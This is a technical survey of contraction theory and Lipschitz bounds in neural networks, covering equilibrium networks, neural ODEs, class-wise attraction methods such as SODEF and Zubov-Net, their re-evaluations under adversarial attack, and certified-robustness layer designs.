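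Bullo and colleagues describe how it works for a layered network. An earlier result by other researchers gives a matrix H, built from the weights and the chosen L, such that the network respects the bound if H is positive definite. Checking this for a trained network becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Manchester's group avoids the check by writing H as PPᵀ, which cannot have a negative eigenvalue. H must also have a particular pattern of zeros and diagonal blocks, or it would not correspond to any network. The group constructs P so that PPᵀ always has this pattern, then recovers the weights from PPᵀ. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network without ever violating the bound.

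The recurrent version, the recurrent equilibrium network, is a linear system whose signals pass through activation functions and back into the system. The network may have to solve an equilibrium equation within each time step. Its designer can require it to contract, to respect a Lipschitz bound from input to output, or both. Bullo and colleagues connect the two requirements by describing contraction as "a form of Lipschitzness of the mapping from initial conditions to solutions". The bound from input to output is the relevant one when a recurrent network receives a perturbed image.

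A Lipschitz bound may reduce accuracy. *Contracting Neural Networks* reports 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the LBEN and 74.0% for MON, both without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). But the paper doesn't report the LBEN's size, so the difference could have other causes.

### Matrix conditions for a Euclidean metric

MON's condition, μ₂(W) < 1, ensures that its equilibrium equation has a unique solution, but not that the firing-rate equation contracts. The slopes in D multiply whole rows of W. This is easy to handle in the ℓ∞ norm, but in a Euclidean norm it can turn a matrix that satisfies MON's condition into one that increases the distance between trajectories. *Contracting Neural Networks* gives conditions that account for the slopes and let the designer choose the metric P.

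The derivation begins with a gap δ between two states. Let z = Wδ be the resulting gap between the activations' inputs and ψ the gap between their outputs. The gap obeys dδ/dt = −δ + ψ, so the system contracts with rate c in the metric P if

2δᵀP(−δ + ψ) + 2cδᵀPδ ≤ 0

This cannot hold for arbitrary ψ, but the activation restricts what ψ can be. If its slope lies between 0 and 1, each ψᵢ has the same sign as zᵢ and is no larger, so ψᵢ(zᵢ − ψᵢ) is never negative. Multiply each of these products by a positive weight 2qᵢ and add them all to the left side. If the total is still at most zero for every δ and ψ, the original expression must be too. Written as a matrix inequality, with the weights qᵢ on the diagonal of Q, the condition is

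[[−2(1 − c)P, P + WᵀQ], [P + QW, −2Q]] ⪯ 0

For a fixed c, a change of variables makes the condition linear, so standard software can search for suitable matrices in polynomial time. Testing every combination of extreme slopes would instead require 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for n neurons.

Some earlier conditions assumed only that activations do not enlarge differences, which allows slopes from −1 to 1. Common activations also never decrease, which narrows the range to 0 to 1. For a single neuron, if slopes can be negative, contraction is guaranteed only when W is between −1 and 1. A weight of −5 and a slope of −1, for example, multiply to 5, which is strong positive feedback. With slopes from 0 to 1, any W below 1 works, because a negative weight can only add damping. At W = −5 and B = 1, the neuron contracts with rate 1, and its equilibrium moves no more than its input does.

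Continuous time also admits more weight matrices than discrete time. The discrete network x ← Ψ(Wx + Bu) jumps straight to its new value. With W = −5, it can overshoot by five times the original gap, so a single neuron needs W between −1 and 1 even if its activation never decreases. The continuous network moves gradually toward the same value and slows down as it gets there. Any matrix that satisfies a discrete condition with factor ρ also satisfies the continuous one, with rate c = (1 − ρ²)/2, or 1 − ρ if the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is applied directly. For ρ = 0.9, these rates are 0.095 and 0.1. An equilibrium network can use the larger set of matrices because only its final state matters, and the averaged iteration finds that state in small steps.

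For symmetric W, the condition gives the best possible rate, which is 1 minus the largest eigenvalue, or 1 if no eigenvalue is positive. A symmetric matrix with eigenvalues −5 and 0.5 has a norm of 5, so it fails the test based on ‖W‖, but the system contracts with rate 0.5. For other matrices, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* calls its conditions "sharp" only in the sense that they are the tightest that this way of combining the activation inequalities can produce. A network that fails them might still contract.

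### A formula for every admissible matrix

To train a network under this condition, one needs weights that satisfy it automatically. Eliminating ψ from the matrix inequality leaves

(P + QW)ᵀQ⁻¹(P + QW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)P

which means that the matrix Q^(−1/2)(P + QW)P^(−1/2) has a norm of at most 2√(1 − c). Writing it as 2√(1 − c) S, where S has a norm of at most 1, and solving for W gives

W = 2√(1 − c) Q^(−1/2) S P^(1/2) − Q⁻¹P

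W satisfies the condition if and only if it has this form. For one neuron, with r² = P/Q, the formula becomes W = 2√(1 − c) S r − r². W can take any value up to 1 − c, which it reaches at S = 1 and r = √(1 − c). With c = 0.1, training can therefore vary S and r freely without W exceeding 0.9. For larger networks, S can be computed from an unrestricted matrix X as S = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2), so ordinary gradient descent works here too. *Contracting Neural Networks* uses the formula for image classifiers whose weights themselves depend on the input.

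The larger set of matrices does not improve the Lipschitz bound. In ordinary distance, the equilibrium's sensitivity is at most K‖B‖/c, where the constant K converts distances in the metric P back to ordinary distance. P can be learned, so training may produce a metric with a large K. A designer who wants robustness as well as contraction has to control c, B and P together.

Nor is contraction necessary for an insensitive equilibrium. *Contracting Neural Networks* gives the example W = [[0, 4], [−4, 0]], for which the firing-rate equation does not contract in any fixed metric. If the slopes of the two neurons alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), each for one unit of time, a gap can grow by a factor of 1.9 per cycle. But μ₂(W) is zero, so MON's condition holds and each input has a unique equilibrium. At equilibrium the gap δ between two states is also the gap between the activations' outputs.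 Adding up the activation inequalities then gives

|δ|² ≤ δᵀWδ + δᵀB(u − v)

The term δᵀWδ is zero because W is antisymmetric, so |δ| is at most ‖B‖ |u − v|. With ‖B‖ = 1, this network cannot amplify a perturbation, whereas the contracting neuron with W = 0.9 amplifies it tenfold.

Finding such an equilibrium may require a different solver. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* points to Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which MON uses and which works for more weight matrices than the contraction condition allows. With n state variables, this method has to invert an n × n matrix, which takes computation that grows as n³. This is practical for small networks, but for large graph networks the paper favors accepting the stricter condition and running the contracting dynamics to find the equilibrium.

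## The case against requiring contraction everywhere

Contraction does harm when it shrinks differences that the network needs. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that a uniform limit on sensitivity stops equilibrium networks from computing steep functions, which is what they do best. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) argues that if every trajectory of a neural ODE approaches the same point, the classes converge too.

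### A contracting update with a steep fixed point

Liu and colleagues start with an update that computes 1/x without dividing:

y ← y − η(xy − 1)

The update y ← y + η(1 − xy), with input 0 < x ≤ 1 and constant 0 < η < 1, has the fixed point y = 1/x. For a given x, each update multiplies the gap between two values of y by 1 − ηx. This factor is below 1 for every allowed x, so the update always contracts. But the fixed point has slope −1/x² with respect to x, so it is very sensitive to the input when x is small. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.101 lowers the fixed point from 10 to about 9.9, a change roughly 100 times as large.

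The slope is steep because contraction becomes slow as x approaches 0. The update is an Euler step of length η for dy/dt = 1 − xy, which contracts with rate c = x. Changing x by a small amount d changes the velocity by yd, so the sensitivity ℓ at the fixed point is y = 1/x. The bound ℓ/c from the theory of perturbed inputs is then 1/x², which matches the magnitude of the true slope. Slow contraction makes the denominator c small and also lets y grow to 1/x before the contraction balances the constant term 1. If x never fell below 0.5, the slope would never be steeper than −4.

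Slow contraction also means slow convergence. With η = 0.5 and y starting at 0, the update takes 7 steps to come within 1% of the answer at x = 1, 90 steps at x = 0.1 and 919 steps at x = 0.01. The slope steepens over these steps. At x = 0.1, it is −8.6 after 10 steps, −72 after 50 and −96 after 100.

### What the theorems prove

Liu and colleagues prove that this example is typical. They call an update G(y, x) regular if it meets two conditions:

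- For each fixed y, it is Lipschitz in the input x, with a constant that grows at most linearly with the size of y.
- For each fixed x, it multiplies gaps in y by at most some μ(x) below 1, and μ(x) varies continuously with x.

The definition allows μ(x) to get arbitrarily close to 1 for some inputs. The theorems also use locally Lipschitz functions, which have a finite Lipschitz constant near each input, though these constants may grow without limit across the domain. For example, 1/x is locally Lipschitz on (0, 1] but has no single Lipschitz constant for the whole interval.

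One theorem states that every locally Lipschitz function is the fixed point of some regular update. The proof constructs the update

G(y, x) = y + ε(x)(F(x) − y)

where F is the target function and ε(x) is a step size between 0 and 1. A constant step size would achieve nothing, because the update would be as steep as F itself. Liu and colleagues instead make ε(x) small wherever F is steep, so that both ε(x) and ε(x)F(x) are Lipschitz. For F(x) = 1/x, the choice ε(x) = ηx turns the formula into the update y − η(xy − 1).

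The other theorem is the converse, that the fixed point of a regular update is always locally Lipschitz. Near any input, μ(x) stays below some number μ < 1, and the fixed point's Lipschitz constant there is at most L/(1 − μ), where L is the update's sensitivity to x. This bound is the discrete form of ℓ/c. The fixed point can become infinitely steep only where μ(x) approaches 1.

Requiring one contraction rate c and one limit on ℓ for all inputs therefore excludes every function steeper than ℓ/c. For example, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 that approximates 1/x between x = 0.1 and x = 1 has an error of at least 2.3 somewhere. Liu and colleagues accept that uniform bounds improve robustness, but recommend building knowledge of the particular problem into the update instead. Their criticism applies to most of the robust equilibrium networks of the previous decade, including NEMON,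 MON and the LBEN.

The objection is to requiring the same contraction rate for every input, since a regular update still contracts for each one. The theorems also don't establish how hard the update is to learn. "Simple" here means Lipschitz, but the constructed update contains ε(x)F(x), which may take as many weights to represent as F does.

Image pixel values between 0 and 1 form a closed and bounded set, and Liu and colleagues prove in a lemma that every locally Lipschitz function on such a set has a finite global constant. The function 1/x lacks one only because its domain excludes 0. A locally Lipschitz target defined on all images therefore always has some uniform bound, and the practical question is whether the designer has set the bound too low.

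### Sensitivity that grows with computation

Liu and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave as the theorems suggest by measuring how strongly the output responds to small input changes after each iteration. They trained two equilibrium networks to sharpen blurred photographs. After one iteration, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.14 in one network and 0.44 in the other. In both, it then rose and levelled off at about 5, while the restored images came closer to the originals. In a network that solves equations of fluid flow, the ratio rose from 23 to 367 over 50 iterations as the average error fell to about 8%.

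They also examined a language model that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Asked to explain the difference between "charge and voltage", the model only repeated the request with slight variations after four passes, and it did much the same for "charge and pay". After eight passes, it explained electricity in the first case and money in the second.

These measurements cover only a limited set of chosen perturbations, so they give lower bounds on the networks' sensitivity. They still support the claim that accuracy and sensitivity can rise together. In each task, however, the correct answer itself changes sharply with the input.

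### Weights that depend on the input

*Contracting Neural Networks* follows this argument while keeping contraction for every image. Its equilibrium network solves

x* = Ψ(W(u)x* + B(u))

where small neural networks compute the weights W(u) and the bias B(u) from the image u. These networks output the free variables in the paper's formula for admissible matrices, so W(u) satisfies the contraction condition whatever the image is.

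| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN | 98.2% | 71.6% | – |
| MON | 99.1% (84,000 weights) | 74.0% (172,000) | 82.0% (854,000) |
| Input-dependent network | 99.33% (89,000) | 78.27% (134,000) | 82.30% (134,000) |

The new network beats MON by about four points on CIFAR-10 with fewer weights. With augmentation, it matches a MON more than six times its size. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the steeper equilibrium, because the new network also draws on a larger set of matrices and processes the image in extra layers before the equilibrium computation.

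Contraction guarantees much less robustness when the weights depend on the input. A single ReLU neuron with B = 1 and a weight W(u) of at most 0.9 contracts with rate at least 0.1 for every input, and its equilibrium is 1/(1 − W(u)). If changing u by 0.1 raises W(u) from 0 to 0.9, the equilibrium moves from 1 to 10, which is 90 times the change in u. If W were fixed at 0.9 and u entered through the bias, the equilibrium would move by only 10 times the change in u. A bound for the input-dependent network has to include the Lipschitz constants of the networks that compute W and B, as well as the size of the state that W multiplies. The paper reports only clean accuracy, so it is unknown how much robustness is lost in exchange for the extra flexibility.

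### Steep functions and image labels

Liu and colleagues respond to worries about sensitivity by calling it "inherent to the target". This is correct, and it also limits their objection. Any accurate method of computing 1/x, including ordinary division, amplifies small errors near 0. Anyone who wants such a function must accept the sensitivity, whatever the architecture.

Image labels are different, because a change too small to see should not change the label. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier scores each class by the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class. Moving the input by some distance changes each score by at most that distance, so every score has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An image of a 3 gives class 3 a score of 0 and every other class a score of −2r or lower. After any perturbation smaller than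 r, the score of class 3 is still above −r and all other scores are below −r.

A uniform bound therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on such images. But this construction memorises its examples, while a trained network has to label images it has never seen. Only experiments with certified classifiers can show how much accuracy a bounded network loses in practice.

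### One resting point for every class

Luo and colleagues' objection applies to networks in which the image sets the starting state. They discuss methods that project the velocity function so that a learned Lyapunov function always decreases. Every trajectory then approaches the same equilibrium, so the features of all the classes converge and the margins between them shrink. The same happens in a contracting neural ODE with fixed weights, because it has a single equilibrium.

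A network that has a separate stable equilibrium for each class therefore can't be contracting on the whole space. For example, the equation dx/dt = x − x³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. States that start at 0.5 and 0.6 are less than 0.00003 apart by time 5, but states that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are 1.66 apart by then, 83 times their original distance. A perturbation fades if the state stays within the same region of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to a given equilibrium, and grows if it moves the state across the border into another region.

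### SODEF and its re-evaluations

An early design of this kind is SODEF, which Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, placed between a feature extractor and a final linear layer. They wanted each clean image's feature vector to lie near a stable equilibrium, so that a perturbed vector would drift back. Their training loss has penalties with three aims at each feature vector:

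- a velocity close to zero
- negative diagonal entries in the Jacobian
- diagonal entries larger in absolute value than the rest of their row combined

A Jacobian that meets the last two conditions in every row also passes the ℓ∞ contraction test, so SODEF encourages contraction only around the training features. The penalties sum over all the rows, so individual rows can still violate the conditions.

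Kang and colleagues prove that their ideal is unattainable for a continuous spread of features. If every point in an open region were an equilibrium, the velocity and its Jacobian would be zero throughout the region, so no point would attract its neighbours. They instead settle for small velocities and a finite number of stable equilibria. They also fix the final layer so that the directions assigned to different classes are as far apart as possible.

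Kang and colleagues reported strong results for SODEF. They added it to a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a method that includes attacked images in training. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, rose from 53.69% to 57.76% at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under an ℓ2 version of AutoAttack was 2% with T = 1 and 79.1% with T = 10.

The jump on CIFAR-100 could reflect real robustness or gradient masking, because contraction shrinks both the effect of a perturbation and the gradient that guides the attack by a factor of exp(−cT). One of the paper's experiments shows a warning sign of masking. On CIFAR-10, SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy against PGD attacks that used its own gradients, but only 34% against attacks that used the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18. Kang and colleagues mention masking as a possible reason for the gap.

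Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) then tested SODEF independently in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Kang and colleagues had also attacked the TRADES network with AutoAttack and passed the resulting images to SODEF. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of these images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues used a stronger version of PGD that kept increasing the loss on every image. SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2% on 1,000 images, below the 53.9% of the TRADES network alone. With a larger base network, SODEF's accuracy fell from the reported 71.28% to 64.20%, compared with 66.56% for the base network alone. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) also found that SODEF lowered the worst-case accuracy of its base network.

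After these tests, there is no evidence that SODEF makes an adversarially trained network more robust. The tests don't refute class-wise attraction in general, because SODEF attaches equilibria to individual images and does not control how far each equilibrium's region of attraction extends.

### A region of attraction for each class

Zubov-Net, the method of Luo and colleagues, tries to control these regions directly. A ResNet-18 turns the image into a starting state, and a neural ODE moves this state until time T. Each class i has a target point cᵢ and a learned function Vᵢ, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The network rescales it to

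Uᵢ = 1 − exp(−Vᵢ)

(The paper calls this function W.) The final state belongs to the class with the smallest Uᵢ, so the functions that describe stability also serve as the classifier.

The method takes its name from a theorem of V. I. Zubov, which gives an equation that U must satisfy for the set U < 1 to be exactly the region of attraction. In terms of V, the equation is

dV/dt = −Φ

where Luo and colleagues choose Φ to be the squared distance to the nearest target point. Training combines three main losses:

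- The consistency loss measures violations of Zubov's equation, both along training trajectories and at nearby states where a search finds larger violations.
- The classification loss lowers U for the correct class at the final state and raises it for the others.
- The separation loss takes points on the border of each class's region and raises the other classes' V there, which pushes the regions apart.

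To find border points, the algorithm searches outward from the target in many directions at once and halves its step whenever it overshoots.

Luo and colleagues also derive a certified radius for an image of class y:

(1 − U_y(x(0))) / (L_φ L_U)

where L_φ and L_U are the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor and of U_y. The proof assumes that the consistency loss is exactly zero, and they show that the regions then don't overlap. But V is finite at every state, so Uᵢ is always below 1. Read literally, each class's region is the whole state space, so the regions must overlap and the loss can never be zero. Defining the regions by a lower level, such as Uᵢ < 0.9, would repair the argument, with 0.9 replacing 1 in the formula. The designer would still have to verify Zubov's equation throughout each region, whereas training checks it only at sampled states.

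### Clean and attacked accuracy

Luo and colleagues compared Zubov-Net with several other networks that use the same feature extractor. One of them, LyaNet (Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022), uses an exponential stability condition as a training loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The middle column averages accuracy under five gradient-based attacks, each at ℓ∞ sizes of 8/255 and 16/255, and the last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255.

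| Network | Clean | Five attacks | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.11% | 40.26% | – |
| Neural ODE | 91.45% | 40.76% | – |
| Global stability by projection | 90.03% | 45.13% | 3.31% |
| SODEF | 90.19% | 47.14% | – |
| LyaNet | 88.34% | 50.19% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29% | 57.12% | 6.84% |

Zubov-Net keeps nearly all of the neural ODE's clean accuracy and has the highest accuracy under attack of the methods tested, but its lead shrinks as the number of classes grows. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it averages 13.91% accuracy under the five attacks, compared with 13.86% for the next best method.

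The five attacks are too weak to show much about robustness. PGD left the undefended ResNet-18 with 52.48% accuracy at 8/255 and 51.97% at 16/255, although doubling the allowed change should help an attacker considerably. The one-step FGSM attack did more damage than PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Zubov-Net also uses Dopri5, one of the adaptive solvers that Huang and colleagues found to interfere with PGD, but the solver can't be the whole explanation because ResNet-18 doesn't have one.

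At 16/255, Zubov-Net's accuracy is 59.37% under PGD, 24.91% under an attack that uses no gradients and 6.84% under AutoAttack. The last figure is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When Luo and colleagues combined Zubov-Net with TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 25.81%. The best adversarially trained network without Zubov-Net reached 25.13%, so nearly all of the combined network's robustness comes from training on attacked images.

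The evidence that global stability harms classification is also weak. The projected network has a single equilibrium for all classes, yet its clean accuracy is only 1.4 points below the neural ODE's on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 points below on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Another experiment supports the argument somewhat better. Luo and colleagues removed the separation loss and let V fall faster than Zubov's equation prescribes. This strengthened the attraction to the equilibrium, but clean accuracy dropped from 90.74% to 89.81%, and accuracy also fell under every perturbation they tried.

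### Small gaps and correct labels

The objection that a single equilibrium erases the differences between classes holds only if the network runs forever. A neural ODE stops at time T, and its trajectories cannot merge before then. Equilibrium networks run until they settle, but each input has its own fixed point, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

A contracting neural ODE moves the classes closer together, but the label depends on which score is highest, and the readout can enlarge a small gap. For example, dx/dt = −x contracts everywhere, while dx/dt = x − x³ has one equilibrium for each class. In both systems, the readout assigns class A if the final state is positive and class B if it is negative. By time 5, a starting state of 0.5 has moved to 0.003 in the contracting system and to 0.9999 in the other. If a perturbation lowers the starting state to 0.1, the final states are 0.0007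 and 0.998. The label is still A in both systems, and it would be for any perturbation smaller than 0.5, because neither system moves a state across zero.

This reply fails when the gaps between states become too small for the computer to represent. With c = 1 and T = 20, states that start a distance of 1 apart end at most 0.000000002 apart. Standard 32-bit numbers near 1 are spaced about 0.0000001 apart, so the computer may store both states as the same number. Vanishing gradients would stall training well before the gaps became that small. At T = 2, neither problem arises.

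Class-wise attraction can therefore improve robustness to input perturbations only by moving the border between classes farther from the images. Well-separated final states are not evidence that the border has moved farther away.

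## Does a contracting state guarantee a robust output?

Contraction, too, can leave the border between classes exactly where it was. The equation dx/dt = −cx contracts at rate c in every direction, and by time T it multiplies the starting state by exp(−cT). Perturbations shrink by this factor, but so do the differences between classes. Suppose a linear readout Vx + b would classify the starting states well. Make its weights exp(cT) times larger and apply it to the final state instead:

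exp(cT)V · exp(−cT)x(0) + b = Vx(0) + b

The designer can make the system contract at any rate, but every image, clean or attacked, gets the same scores as it would without the dynamics, so the contraction adds no robustness.

In the 2025 experiments by Zakwan and colleagues, T is 0.1, and a network that passes their test is guaranteed to contract at rate 1. Increasing the readout weights by 10.5% would cancel that guaranteed shrinkage. Their readout is an ordinary fully connected layer, and they state no bound on its weights.

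### Bounding the readout

Limiting the readout's weights does not by itself ensure that a contracting state gives a robust output. With two classes and a single score whose sign gives the label, the certified radius is the size of the score divided by L. Multiplying b by exp(−cT) while keeping V fixed multiplies every score and L by the same factor, so the labels and certified radii stay the same.

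*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves more generally that, for any division of the inputs into two closed classes, there is a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 whose sign gives the same labels. A Lipschitz bound therefore limits how steeply the score can change, but not where the decision boundary runs. If the boundary passes close to an image, the bounded network gives that image a score near zero.

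Contraction helps only if it shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks the margin. This can happen when some directions shrink faster than others. In the earlier system with rates 1 and 5, suppose that an image starts at (1, 0) and that the readout adds the two coordinates. Without the dynamics, the border is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which passes 0.71 from the image. With the dynamics, the score at T = 2 is exp(−2)x₁ + exp(−10)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the starting coordinates. The border in the space of starting states is then almost vertical and passes 1.00 from the image.

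A readout can undo this as well, by giving x₂ a weight 2,981 times as large as that of x₁. But if the weight vector is limited to a length of 1, weights in this ratio give the image a score of only 0.00005, whereas the weights (1, 0) give it 0.135. A loss that requires a large score then favours x₁. The limit and the margin are both necessary, because the fragile border could have large scores if the weights were unlimited, and the loss would not penalise its small scores if no margin were required.

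The scale of the scores affects how much training increases the margin. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). At a margin of 5, the loss is 0.007, so training does little to increase the margin further. At a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47, and training continues to increase it. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing all the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, is equivalent to dividing L by τ. With a bounded readout, dx/dt = −cx thus acts as a temperature of exp(cT). This could change which classifier training produces, although it makes no new classifier possible. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature in Lipschitz-bounded networks raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers accuracy on clean images.

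### Norms and metrics

Zakwan and colleagues define contraction in the Euclidean norm but test attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.03. An attack that changes all 784 pixels by 0.03 has a Euclidean norm of 0.84.

Other kinds of data, such as graphs and text, need different distances. In a graph, an attacker may add or remove connections as well as change the values at the nodes, and Murari and Sherry point out that simple Euclidean distance is a poor measure of such an attack. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates based on the number of edits a sentence can undergo before its label might change.

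When a network contracts in a weighted metric, the bound on its output can include a constant factor that outweighs the contraction. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, call a discrete system contracting if the gap between any two trajectories after k steps is at most Kαᵏ times the initial gap, where α is below 1 and K can be any positive number. Zakwan and colleagues require K = 1. With K = 10 and α = 0.9, the bound allows a 16-layer network to enlarge a perturbation by up to 85%, and it guarantees a reduction only from the 22nd layer on.

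The constant K comes from converting distance in the metric back into ordinary distance. The earlier two-coordinate system, for example, needed K = 10 for a rate of just 0.5. A certificate has to include K in L, so the radius is divided by K.

### Steps that are too long

Let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the state. An Euler step of length h is sure to contract if h is below 2c/ℓ². With c = 1 and ℓ = 10, this limit is 0.02. Katende (2025) proves the same limit for residual networks in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*.

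Some systems really do need steps this short. The following one contracts at rate 1 while it rotates quickly:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁ − x₂

With ω = √99, ℓ is exactly 10. The exact solution shrinks every gap to 37% of its size in one unit of time. An Euler step multiplies the squared gap by 1 − 2h + 100h², which gives very different results for different step lengths:

| Step length | Steps | Gap after one unit of time |
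|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 times the original |
| 0.02 | 50 | unchanged |
| 0.01 | 100 | 61% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 39% |

The ten-step network would amplify perturbations 19-fold, although the differential equation behind it contracts. Zakwan and colleagues use h = 0.01. For c = 1, this satisfies the limit on h only if ℓ is below about 14, and their penalty sets no upper bound on ℓ. With a larger ℓ, the network may still contract, but the general theorem no longer guarantees it.

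### Penalties at sampled states

A penalty on the Jacobian at the training states can be exactly zero while the system expands elsewhere. Consider

dx/dt = −sin(2πx)/π

and suppose that every training image starts within 1/6 of 0 (class A) or within 1/6 of 1 (class B). Each trajectory moves toward the nearer of these two points and never leaves its interval. The Jacobian, −2cos(2πx), is at most −1 there, so the condition with ρ = 2 holds at every state that training visits. Between 1/4 and 3/4, however, the Jacobian is positive and neighbouring states move apart.

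Suppose the readout chooses class A if the final state is below 0.5. A designer who took the zero penalty as proof of contraction at rate 1 would set L to exp(−1), or 0.37, for T = 1. A state that starts at 1/6 ends at 0.025, which is 0.475 below the threshold, so the designer would certify a radius of 0.475/0.37 = 1.29. But any state that starts above 0.5 ends above 0.5, and 0.5 is only 0.33 from 1/6, so the certified radius is almost four times too large.

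Zakwan and colleagues do not calculate how far the contraction extends around the sampled states, although one could do so from a bound on how fast the Jacobian changes. In the example, the Jacobian changes by at most 4π per unit of distance, so its value of −2 at x = 0 guarantees a contraction rate of at least 1 within 0.08 of that point, but an attacker can go farther. Checking more states is impractical in high dimensions because testing two values of each coordinate in a state with 6,272 coordinates would take 2⁶²⁷² checks. A condition on the weights avoids these checks because it covers all states at once.

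### Bounding every layer and training for margin

The networks in Brau and colleagues' tutorial have a bound on the whole map from image to scores, including the encoder and the readout. Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

A linear layer doesn't amplify perturbations, measured in the Euclidean norm, if the largest singular value of its weight matrix W is at most 1. One early method, Parseval Networks, adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity, which pushes W toward an orthogonal matrix but doesn't guarantee that it becomes one. Other methods train free parameters and compute W from them with a formula that always satisfies the bound. A third group starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies them by small rotations at each training step, which keeps them orthogonal.

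The second part of the repair is the margin. Brau and colleagues warn that a bounded network trained without regard to margin may produce certificates that are correct but close to zero. To certify a radius ε, the margin has to exceed √2 Lε, so one can train with the loss

max(0, √2 Lε − margin)

where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero only when the network both labels the image correctly and certifies it at radius ε. Another method, GloRo, adds an extra "abstain" class whose score is that of the runner-up plus √2 Lε. The predicted class beats this extra class exactly when the prediction has a certificate, so ordinary cross-entropy training also trains for certification.

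Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. ResNet-56's large margin did not indicate robustness because its scores change much faster with the input than the other network's do.

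Layers that shrink differences can even reduce the certified radius. Suppose each of 32 layers has a Lipschitz bound of 1 but multiplies the differences that matter for the label by 0.9. The margin falls to 3.4% of its original size while the network's bound stays at 1, so the certified radius shrinks in the same proportion. Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that several kinds of layer that don't have to be orthogonal become nearly orthogonal by the end of training for certification.

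### A residual layer that cannot expand

An ordinary residual layer x + f(x) is hard to bound in this way because the two terms could change in the same direction. The general bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of f, so the bound is above 1 unless f is constant. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) omits residual connections from its designs for this reason.

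A gradient-flow layer avoids the difficulty by giving f a particular form:

F(x) = x − hWᵀσ(Wx + b)

This is an Euler step of length h for a state that moves downhill on a convex energy surface, as in the Hamiltonian network with Ω and κ set to zero. If the slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1 and h ≤ 2/‖W‖², the layer cannot increase the distance between any two states.

To prove this, write the difference between the activations' outputs as

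σ(Wx + b) − σ(Wy + b) = DW(x − y)

where D is a diagonal matrix. Each of its entries is the average slope of σ between the two inputs to that neuron, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the layer's outputs is then

F(x) − F(y) = (I − hWᵀDW)(x − y)

For any unit vector v, vᵀWᵀDWv = Σᵢ dᵢ(Wv)ᵢ², which is at least 0 and at most |Wv|² ≤ ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀDW therefore lie between 0 and ‖W‖², and those of I − hWᵀDW lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1. If h ≤ 2/‖W‖², the eigenvalues of I − hWᵀDW all lie between −1 and 1. A symmetric matrix with eigenvalues in this range cannot lengthen a vector, so F does not expand distances.

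The proof uses the transpose Wᵀ to make the matrix symmetric, and it requires nonnegative slopes. A slope of −1 would allow an eigenvalue of 1 + h‖W‖², so the layer could expand. *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* (2018) uses the same argument for h = 1, where the condition becomes ‖W‖ ≤ √2.

Ehrhardt and colleagues give another proof that works for any convex energy V whose gradient has Lipschitz constant ℓ. By a result called the Baillon–Haddad theorem, the gradients g = ∇V(x) and k = ∇V(y) satisfy

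(g − k)ᵀ(x − y) ≥ |g − k|²/ℓ

Expanding the squared distance after an Euler step and applying this inequality gives

|F(x) − F(y)|² ≤ |x − y|² + (h² − 2h/ℓ)|g − k|²

The last term is at most zero if h ≤ 2/ℓ, which allows steps of up to 0.2 for ℓ = 10. The general limit for a contracting system with c = 1 was 0.02, because it also has to hold for systems with rotation, which a gradient flow doesn't have.

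The layer does not necessarily contract. If all its ReLU neurons are inactive, D is zero and every gap between inputs stays the same. Adding a term −κx to the velocity would make the system contract, but this term shrinks all directions equally, just as dx/dt = −cx does. At the longest allowed step, a layer with one neuron, W = 1 and b = 0 computes −|x|. This function has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at the corner, so it folds the line without shrinking either half.

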